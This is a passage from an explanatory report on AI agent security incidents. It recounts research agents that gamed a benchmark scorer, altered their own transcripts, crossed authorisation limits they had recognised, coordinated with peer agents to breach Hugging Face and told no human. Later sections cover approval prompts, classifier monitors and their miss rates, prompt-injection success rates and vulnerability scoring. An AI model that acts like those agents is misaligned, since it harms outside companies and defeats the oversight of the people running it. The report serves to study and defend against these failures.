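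Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. The timeline it later published covers about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to do the forensic work, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model itself. The commercial models refused because they had trouble telling defenders from attackers, a difficulty that GTG-1002 had exploited earlier.

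OpenAI first connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. Its staff were investigating an alert from the previous day about activity in OpenAI's own systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI stopped the test, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

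### Why the agents wanted to understand the scorer

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The bug-sorting agent that closes unresolved reports to shorten its queue is a simple example. In ExploitGym, OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, but the agent only had to produce a flag.

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because the benchmark's published paper had led them to expect that a second model would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. METR found that OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. Their later efforts were largely based on this mistaken expectation.

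Because of that belief, the agents tried to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. Some tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, and the alterations all appear to have been small tests. Other agents looked for information about how the scorer worked. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might reveal it.

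METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
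| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% mainly by solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier run could help with both.

Hugging Face's explanation differs somewhat from METR's. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agent expected to find the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions at Hugging Face. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR's explanation fits the agents' situation better because many of them were already confident that their task had no solution to steal. METR also drew on the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face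 had to infer their purpose from their actions.

A simple model shows how a score can turn somebody else's system into a means:

value of an action = p − w × h

Here p is how much the action raises the chance of passing, h is the expected harm to others, and w is the weight the agent gives to that harm. When a task is impossible, no permitted action raises the chance of passing. Stopping has a value of zero, so even a small chance of learning something useful from Hugging Face is worth more, unless w is large enough for the weighted harm to outweigh it. The agent can therefore choose the attack without any hostility towards Hugging Face.

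### What the message board changed

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the shared package service to post a request for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. If the agents had worked alone, each would have had to find the credentials and a way into Hugging Face itself.

Several agents each contributed part of the attack. One suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. A second found some, posted them, and later discovered a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A third repeated that result and shared the method. Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%, and some agents began to coordinate the others.

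The board also changed what some agents were trying to achieve. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but could help the others learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressed them to keep a promise to take part. One reluctant volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." The score model above cannot explain this choice if p is only the agent's own chance of passing. The agent had also started to value the group's chances, although nobody at OpenAI had given it that goal.

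No human had authorised these requests, but agents often treated them as assignments. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature shows which agent sent a request, so it can address the insecure communication on OWASP's list, but it does not show that the sender was authorised to make the request.

### Correction, objection and silence

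The agents did correct one another on technical questions. When their working environments began to restart unexpectedly, they first blamed a lack of memory, but dropped that explanation as other agents reported restarts without a memory shortage. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong.

The agents' belief that the scorer was strict lasted longer, probably because it was much harder to test. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not report whether it had passed. Each new agent found hundreds of messages from others who assumed the scorer was strict. The agents had all drawn on the same paper and on each other, so their agreement added little evidence, much like Doug and Mira's agreement when they checked their owner's identity.

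Discussion did even less to correct the decision to attack. The transcripts show that the agents often recognised the limit and crossed it anyway, contrary to an early suggestion by Fortune (2026) that they might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Mythos 5, by contrast, had explained away real targets as simulated.

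METR found a few exceptions:

- One agent called the attack malicious and decided not to take part.
- Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen access.
- A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

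The veto shows that an objection from another agent could change a decision. It was also oddly selective, since the agent that objected to a polite email used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune, similarly described an agent that behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do.

No agent alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it and did not look for one, and some posted to the message board instead.

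### Whether the group caused the attack

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. This rate may not apply to agents in general, because those that found the board were usually ones with impossible tasks that were already looking for a way to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most 7% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

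To measure the board's influence, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without it. METR could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from use. *MemPoison* tested a narrower question in a controlled benchmark and found that false records from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users. This supports the idea that agents give too much weight to what other agents write. But most of the messages that spread the Hugging Face attack were accurate reports of what had worked.

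The incident therefore differs from the cascading failures on OWASP's list, which start from a false signal. Checking each message for accuracy would have caught the mistaken belief about the scorer, but not the working credentials or the methods for using them.

### Containment, training or the test itself

People have explained the incident as a failure of containment, a failure of training, or the predictable result of a hacking test with reduced refusals.

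The argument that the breach was a containment failure is based on missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. In early July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

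Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but weak containment does not explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI looks for the explanation in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating, attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. It suspects that the model had learned to cooperate through an official messaging tool and then extended the habit to improvised channels.

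This account explains both the persistence and the cooperation, but it comes from the company's review of its own model. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. An increase during training also does not show how much each reward contributed. Measuring a reward's contribution would require training comparable models without that reward.

The third explanation starts with how OpenAI designed the test. OpenAI asked capable models to hack, removed the classifiers, gave some models several days to work, and included tasks the models could not solve. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

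But the agents had instructions to attack one program by one method, and OpenAI had not built the research model to comply with every request. Similar behaviour had also appeared earlier, outside hacking tests, though the hacking test made it far more dangerous. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the linked files, so it tried to reach the internet through the package service. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note asking other agents for it.

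The three explanations are compatible if each explains a different part of what happened. Training best explains why the agents were willing to cross limits, the impossible tasks gave them a reason to do so, and weak containment let them reach another company.

### From the test to deployed agents

OpenAI emphasises that its products have protections that these agents lacked. After the incident, it measured how often models compromised forbidden infrastructure during ExploitGym, using either the simple instructions it gives research models or the instructions and software from a commercial product. The commercial setup reduced the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also found that Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have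 flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

These results are a good reason not to apply the incident's rates to commercial agents, but they do not show that the risk is negligible when many agents can share what they find. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to find the credentials and post them for the rest. But so few agents might never have built a message board or discovered the later steps.

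The test supports firmer conclusions about how such a failure can happen. Ordinary applications also give agents tasks they cannot complete, for instance because a file is missing or a permission is wrong. Companies that run many agents often let them write to the same package stores, ticket queues or document folders. Developers can give agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. Anthropic's internal model used this option every time in the replays that offered it. Developers can also treat anything one agent leaves for another as untrusted input, and use ordinary code rather than the receiving agent to decide whether a peer's request carries any authority.

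## Approval prompts: when people check an agent's decisions

If an agent has to ask before it acts, a person can stop a bad decision before it does harm. Many coding agents ask for approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code pauses and asks the developer to approve or reject most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

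*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that software enforces some of an agent's approval checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions to the agent. Replit's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent deleted the database despite it.

### What the reviewer would need to know

An approval prompt shows the proposed action, sometimes with a short description that the agent wrote. The prompt can leave out most of what a person needs to judge the action. In one example from Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent listed the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

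To judge that request, a reviewer would need to know whose job it was, whether anyone still needed it, and how the agent had chosen it. The command is valid, so reading it more carefully would not help. A prompt in the Cline case would have had the same weakness, because it would have shown an ordinary package installation but not the script inside the package. The reviewer could look up the job's owner or read the package's code, but that takes minutes, while approving takes a second.

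### Why approval becomes a habit

Developers who use approval prompts make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 minutes a day, and the developer would see about one dangerous command in a five-day week. For the other 999 requests, the developer would give the same approval after reading them as without reading them.

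The developer therefore learns that checking makes no difference. A professor at Drexel University gives a similar explanation in an October 2026 Inc. Russia article. An AI system may work reliably for months, so staff get used to checks that rarely change the result, yet they are still expected to step in when it fails. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

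This loss of attention is called approval fatigue, and it leads some users to remove the check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Measuring whether reviewers pay attention requires a request that they should reject.

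### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, mainly for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

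Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it decides to block, it reasons through the same information and decides again.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

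The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Hostile text on a web page therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5 supports this design: an automated monitor flagged far more of the model's harmful actions when researchers removed the model's reasoning from the monitor's input. Without the tool results, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

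### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier on ordinary work, on real actions that had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to send private data out. It later hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the evaluation's overall result.

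| Actions tested | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary use | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Anthropic, March |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% missed | Anthropic, March |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% missed | Anthropic, March |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% missed | Anthropic, August |
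| Risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% missed | Machine Heart |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

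Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by accepting more interruptions. The quick first decision missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second decision cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

The classifier's 17% miss rate is more serious when an agent keeps trying after a block. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that proposed three would get at least one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Anthropic tells the agent not to look for a way around a block, but the agent can disregard this instruction.

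Much of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues chose tasks where permission was hard to judge, which is the classifier's known weakness. Also, many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use, but it shows how much the protection depends on clear requests.

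Results for prompt injection vary as well. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The average attack success rate against the latest models was already only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much auto mode adds. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in an independent test in August 2026, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to execute hostile code in three or four of five runs in each of three configurations. The commissioned test had not included his attack, so both results can be correct.

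### A dangerous command among routine ones

Auto mode's error rates are hard to judge without comparing them to those of the people it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

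Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. When Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But they missed about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and fewer prompts alone would not have made their review reliable.

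The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than an engineer protecting a live database, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing it, but weaker evidence of how often professionals do so in their own work.

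Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

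### When the agent's explanation persuades the reviewer

OWASP's list for agents includes human-agent trust exploitation, in which someone exploits a person's trust in an agent to get that person to approve something harmful. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists deception, emotional manipulation and fake explanations as methods. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* adds authority bias, the tendency to accept a claim because it seems to come from an expert.

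The IT-operations agent that added a correct version number to an attacker's false diagnosis could have misled a reviewer in this way. Its explanation seemed to support the proposed repair, but both came from the same false record, so an engineer would have had no independent evidence for approving the repair. An agent that makes an honest mistake can persuade a reviewer in the same way.

An Anthropic experiment published in October 2026 measured how strongly an agent's arguments affect experts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to choose between two reasonable methods at four points. Each time, the researchers randomly chose which method the agent would argue for, without telling the analysts.

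The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% credited the agent. The effect on their final recommendation was weaker.

The experiment shows that an agent can steer an expert's judgement, but not that experts will approve something harmful. Both options were defensible and the agent had instructions not to distort the data, so following it was not a mistake.

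TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. When AI suggestions were false, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. A confident reviewer has a similar reason not to look further, although these participants were answering questions rather than reviewing an agent's actions.

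### When human review works

People are better at catching visible failures than hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants Python programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Each participant worked under three conditions: the agent's code was correct, had a defect that the available checks did not reveal, or had a defect that made the checks fail.

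Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one admitted to not reading much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". A useful approval prompt therefore has to show the likely effect of an action, such as the number of live records a command would delete.

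Review also works better when requests are rare and clearly described. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, and one decision covers many steps. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it shows that they don't approve everything by habit. In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced coding-agent users preferred to check in at key milestones.

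A few minutes of investigation are easier to justify when an action is consequential. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that has all three of the rule's risky properties needs supervision, such as human approval. A human maintainer's refusal kept Mythos 5's malicious code out of an open-source project, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The user also has an advantage in the cases that are hardest for the classifier, because the user knows what they meant by "clean up".

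Reversible actions need less attention at approval because a developer can review the agent's edits all at once when the work is finished and restore the earlier version if something is wrong. This fails if the agent can also delete the earlier version, as the PocketOS agent did with the backups.

### Approving each step or setting limits first

Instead of approving each step, people can decide in advance what the agent can reach. A command run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, cannot delete a database the sandbox cannot access. This limit stays the same no matter how many commands the agent runs or how it explains them. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and without the user's keys or cloud credentials.

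Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and any task that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. Limits also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs, such as when the bug-sorting agent closes a real security warning.

Approval prompts and limits on an agent's access work best together when the limits cover routine work and a person decides only on exceptions. For example, a company could let an agent change a copy of its database freely but give it no credentials for the live one. An engineer would then read the finished change, test it and apply it. This replaces hundreds of small approvals with one decision, which the engineer can base on test results as well as the agent's explanation.

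## How these failures differ from classic software vulnerabilities

A developer can usually remove a classic vulnerability by correcting the code, configuration or design, and then test that it is gone. Most of the failures in the earlier sections had no such fix. For example, Microsoft limited what Copilot could load from outside content, but its model still cannot reliably identify whose instructions it should follow.

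| Case | Attacker | What went wrong in the decision | Permission that made it harmful | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Sender of an email | Copilot followed a stranger's instructions | Access to the employee's files, and images from outside in its answers | Microsoft stripped certain links and images |
| Cline | Author of an issue title | The agent apparently treated installing a package as part of sorting | Shell commands, and a cache shared with the release job | Cline removed the agent and replaced its credentials |
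| Gemini's memory | Author of a document, in a demonstration | Gemini took an ordinary "yes" as a request to save false facts | Writing to long-term memory | None reported |
| GTG-1002 | The agent's own operators | Claude accepted that they were authorised testers | Running attack tools against outside networks | Anthropic banned the accounts and improved detection |
| Replit | None | The agent deleted data during a code freeze | One database for development and live data | Replit separated the two |
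| Invented packages | None, until someone registers the name | The model names a package that does not exist | Installing packages without a check | npm removed one malicious package, but models still invent names |
| Mythos 5 on PyPI | None | The model explained away signs that the internet was real | Open internet access, with cyber classifiers off | PyPI removed the package, and newer models did better in simulations |
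| Hugging Face | None outside the test | Agents put their score above a limit they had recognised | A route to the internet and exposed credentials, with cyber classifiers off | Hugging Face replaced credentials, and OpenAI withdrew the research model |

Nearly every repair changed what the agent could access, removed the agent, or cleaned up afterwards. The only evidence that later models make better decisions is for Mythos 5, and it comes from Anthropic's own simulations.

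### Where the defect lies

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No single weight makes Copilot follow instructions in a stranger's email, so a developer can't remove that behaviour by deleting a faulty line of code. Most of the cases also involved an identifiable defect, such as a filter that missed some links or a token with excessive permissions.

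Some classic vulnerabilities, like these failures, can't be traced to a single line of code. Every part of Hardy's compiler worked as intended, and the flaw came from combining permissions from two sources. But the administrators could have separated those permissions without changing how the compiler translated programs. By contrast, nobody knows how to adjust a model's weights so that it refuses every hostile email and still follows every legitimate request.

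### Whether anyone can reproduce it

A tester who repeats the steps of a classic attack usually gets the same result, though some flaws appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Results can vary much more with an agent, because the model usually picks each token partly at random, and the web pages, memory and messages it reads may have changed since the original run.

Investigators can still reproduce the rate of a failure, even when they can't predict the outcome of a single run. For example, Anthropic's internal model stopped its attack in the original run but did so in only 5.5% of replays. Some failures are also very stable, such as the invented package names that reappeared every time Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt.

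To measure a failure rate, investigators need the model version, the full context, the memory and every tool result. Baek and colleagues chose 22 experimental studies that had published code, data or other materials, but they still list incomplete records of this kind among the limits on reproducing research into agent attacks. Investigators also need access to the model itself. METR could not measure how much the message board contributed to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model.

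### How testing finds it

Programmers can often find a classic flaw by searching the code for a known mistake, and a single successful test proves that it exists. Testers can't search a model's weights for a tendency to accept false bug reports, so they have to put the agent in a situation and watch what it does. Researchers found most of the failures in this report that way.

A single test run is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs of the same situation to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They also have to think of the situation first. The test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, for example, did not include the attack that Rehberger used successfully on the same product.

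A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against someone who studies it and changes the attack. Baek and colleagues report that few of the studies they reviewed tested for this.

### Why a low failure rate may not protect

Suppose an agent follows a hostile instruction in a proportion p of attempts. If every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

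chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. An agent that resists 99% of attempts may therefore do little to deter an attacker who can send email at almost no cost.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. It is lower when some situations are much more vulnerable than others. If one of 100 agents always obeys a particular email and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is 1%. But sending that email 100 times to one agent chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because the outcome depends entirely on which agent was chosen.

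The prompt-injection results for Claude models, which The Decoder and Schneier on Security reported, show a milder version of this effect. The formula overestimates how quickly repeated attempts succeed:

| Model | Success rate with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
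| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

This is probably because the benchmarks average over many scenarios, including some where almost every attempt fails. The measured figures are still many times higher than the single-attempt rates, so the formula correctly predicts an increase but gets its size wrong.

The chance of at least one success is higher than the formula gives when attackers learn from failure. If the chance per attempt rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95% instead of 63%. Attackers can also practice on a copy of the target. Khan's issue title worked in every attempt on his copy of Cline's setup, so someone who had practiced there might have needed only one attempt on the real agent. A defender who notices the early failures can lower the attacker's chance by blocking the sender.

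The same arithmetic applies without an attacker if n is the number of tasks the agent performs. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a destructive mistake on each task has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 independent tasks. Mistakes cluster when agents work under the same conditions. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents faced impossible tasks and made the same false assumption about the scorer, so they failed at about the same time. A company running many copies of one agent may therefore have no incidents for months and then hundreds in an afternoon.

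### What a fix changes

A patch for a classic flaw changes the code, and everyone who installs it gets the same protection. The patch can fail or introduce another defect, but testers can check it by repeating the original attack.

Retraining a model changes the likelihood of many behaviors at once. Anthropic tried extra training tasks on Mythos 5 that reduced its biased reasoning but did not eliminate it. The company had earlier suspected that such tasks made the model lazy.

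Limiting an agent's access is closer to patching software. However Replit's agent reasons, it cannot reach live records through a development database that does not contain them. But this protection covers only that route. PocketOS's agent found a token that let it reach production from the test system. Repairing an agent with memory also requires fixing its stored records, because a corrected model can still act on an old false record.

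### Who is responsible

With ordinary software, the supplier is usually responsible for fixing the code and the customer for installing the fix. An agent may depend on a company that trained the model, another that built the product, an operator that chose the permissions and a user who gave the instructions. Each may control a safeguard that would have prevented a given failure.

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak by itself because it ran the product on its own servers. In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, PocketOS, its hosting provider Railway and Cursor's agent all contributed to the loss. An agent can't revoke a token or compensate a customer, so the companies that trained and deployed it have to take responsibility for its decisions.

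A reasonable rule is to hold each party responsible for the controls it had. Cline is then responsible for giving shell access to an agent that strangers could instruct, and Anthropic for how readily its model followed their instructions. GTG-1002's operators bear most of the blame for their attacks, since they lied to get the agent's help. The rule is harder to apply when each party reasonably expected another to provide the safeguard, as Anthropic and Irregular apparently did with the internet connection.

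Responsibility can also fall between teams in one company. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a 2026 OWASP report argues that separate teams should not handle safety and security when an agent acts on live data. OWASP's example is the Replit deletion, because an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the deletion.

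Reporting laws add to the pressure to decide quickly. According to Help Net Security, the EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incidents with the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days. A company may need to work out whether it has had a security incident, a model incident or both before it knows which deadlines apply.

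### What a CVE record can name

CVE, the register that gave EchoLeak its number, lets suppliers and customers refer to the same flaw, but its records do not rank flaws. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that organisations also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and whether those attackers can reach the affected system.

The CVE register works best when a flaw belongs to a particular product and has a fix. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVE records proposed for models don't meet these conditions. It sorts the proposals into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data or being manipulated by hostile input. NVIDIA accepts CVE records for the software flaws, but would handle tampering through supply-chain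 checks and statistical behaviour through application design.

NVIDIA suggests two questions for deciding whether a model's failure should get a vulnerability record. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property. The second is whether a record would help users of that particular model find and correct the problem, or would only restate that an attack works on models in general. NVIDIA believes the answers almost always rule out a record. It allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data an attacker has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify and avoid the specific altered weights.

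EchoLeak fits this approach because its record names Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Microsoft could repair the filters, rather than the language model inside it. Mythos 5 fits less well because, given the same history, it started the attack on the GitHub project far more often than three other models did. The behavior was therefore not a general property of language models, and a warning about Mythos 5 could have helped a user choose another model.

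To issue a CVE record for Mythos 5, someone would still have to decide what failure rate counts as a vulnerability. In Anthropic's simulations, even the model with the lowest rate had some severely harmful runs. If any rate above zero counted, all of the models would need a record. Any higher threshold would depend on the test, and each new version would need retesting.

CVE guidance on AI products was still unsettled in late 2025. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when flaws in these products, including cases of prompt injection, should receive CVE numbers. Its working group said, as NVIDIA does, that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical flaws in its products that could compromise its systems, software or data.

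The security company Zafran writes that prompt-injection problems typically receive no CVE number because they concern behaviour rather than a discrete defect that can be patched. EchoLeak is an exception. Accidents fit the CVE system even less well. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial AI. None of these categories covers an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

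### Scoring severity with CVSS and AIVSS

CVSS, the usual severity score, rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what access or user involvement it needs, and what damage it does. It has no field for the share of attempts in which a model obeys the attacker, or for how many further steps an agent can take on its own.

The current version, CVSS 4.0, handles one agent problem better than its predecessor. Microsoft and NIST disagreed over EchoLeak's "scope" field, which recorded whether the damage crossed into another component. CVSS 4.0 replaces that field with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to systems beyond it. Assessors can still disagree about where one system ends, but readers can see from the ratings how much harm each assessor assigned to either side of that boundary.

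OWASP developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, to add the effects of autonomy. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates that version to 19 March 2026. An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten features of the agent, such as its tools, its long-term memory and its freedom to act without approval. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation is:

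uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor falls from 1 with weak protection to 0.67 with strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this 2.1, or low, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage small. The assistant gets full marks for six features:

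- control through natural language;
- use of broad context;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- reasoning that outsiders can't inspect;
- long-term memory;
- the ability to change its own goals.

It gets half a mark for autonomy and none for tools, changing identities or working with other agents. The ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no effective protection, the final score is 7.1, which is high.

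In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. Under the formula, removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to change its own goals would lower the overall score to 5.5. Reducing the CVSS score to zero without changing the agent would lower the overall score only to 6.3.

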